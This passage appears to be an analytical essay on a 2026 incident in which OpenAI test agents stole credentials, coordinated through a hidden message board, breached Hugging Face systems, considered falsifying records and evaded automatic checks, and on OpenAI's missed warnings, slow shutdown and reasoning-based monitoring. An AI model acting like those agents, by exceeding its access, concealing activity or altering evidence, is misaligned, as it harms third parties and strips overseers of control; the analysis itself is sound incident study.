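Judged by the attack alone, Wiener was right. The alert that made OpenAI act came more than eight days after the first theft of data and six days after the attack ended, and it wasn't about Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its own agents had taken, and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

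OpenAI did not stop the attack, and Hugging Face stopped only part of it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents shut down at the same moment, including all eleven the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why, but suspected that some outside process had ended the runs. Without that lucky shutdown, Hugging Face would have had many more agents to deal with when it cut off access the next day.

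The longer record counts against Wiener's explanation, because people had earlier chances to intervene. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. The clearest example came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and knew that its agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They could have stopped the run but decided, for reasons unrelated to the agents' speed, that they didn't need to.

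OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the importance of the message board at the time, although other employees had seen it. So the cause may not have been simple overconfidence in the machine either, and is closer to the missing information in Wiener's example of locomotor ataxia. OpenAI could have shut down the tests at any time, but it had no reliable way for the people who had noticed something to reach the people who would have understood it.

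The repair of 6 July also resembles a scene in Goethe's poem, in which the apprentice chops the broom in two with an axe and both halves carry water. OpenAI erased the agents' board and fixed the flaws it knew about, but it left the impossible tasks in place and kept using models that had learned to look for channels like it. The agents had a new board the day after testing resumed.

OpenAI has since set itself a timetable for future alerts. Its monitoring should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The July record gives a rough idea of what this could achieve. If the monitoring had detected the first theft of data at 04:38 on 11 July, staff would have paused the agents by 05:38. That would have been too late to keep the stolen credentials from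 the other agents, because the credentials were on the board by 05:04. But it would have been more than ten hours before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers, early enough for human correction to prevent most of the harm.

According to OpenAI, its present monitoring, which relies partly on a system that reads the agents' written reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. This estimate is likely to be somewhat generous, because OpenAI made it after it knew what to look for. It also depends on agents continuing to write down their plans. In July they were very open, even about falsifying their records, and nearly all the attempts at concealment that investigators found were aimed at automatic checks. One agent considering how to alter the evidence wondered whether its reasoning was recorded: "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Nobody knows whether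 agents would be as open if they expected people to read their reasoning.

Stopping also took longer than deciding to stop. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to end the runs. During that time, agents took full control of a machine in OpenAI's infrastructure. At 17:34, three minutes before the shutdown began, one of them solved its assigned task in the intended way. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by the next day and reported all work with the research model's family shut down by 23 July. It then found another version from that family still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI had to find out what was running before it could shut everything down, whereas its 2025 rollback of GPT-4o involved a single, publicly visible product.
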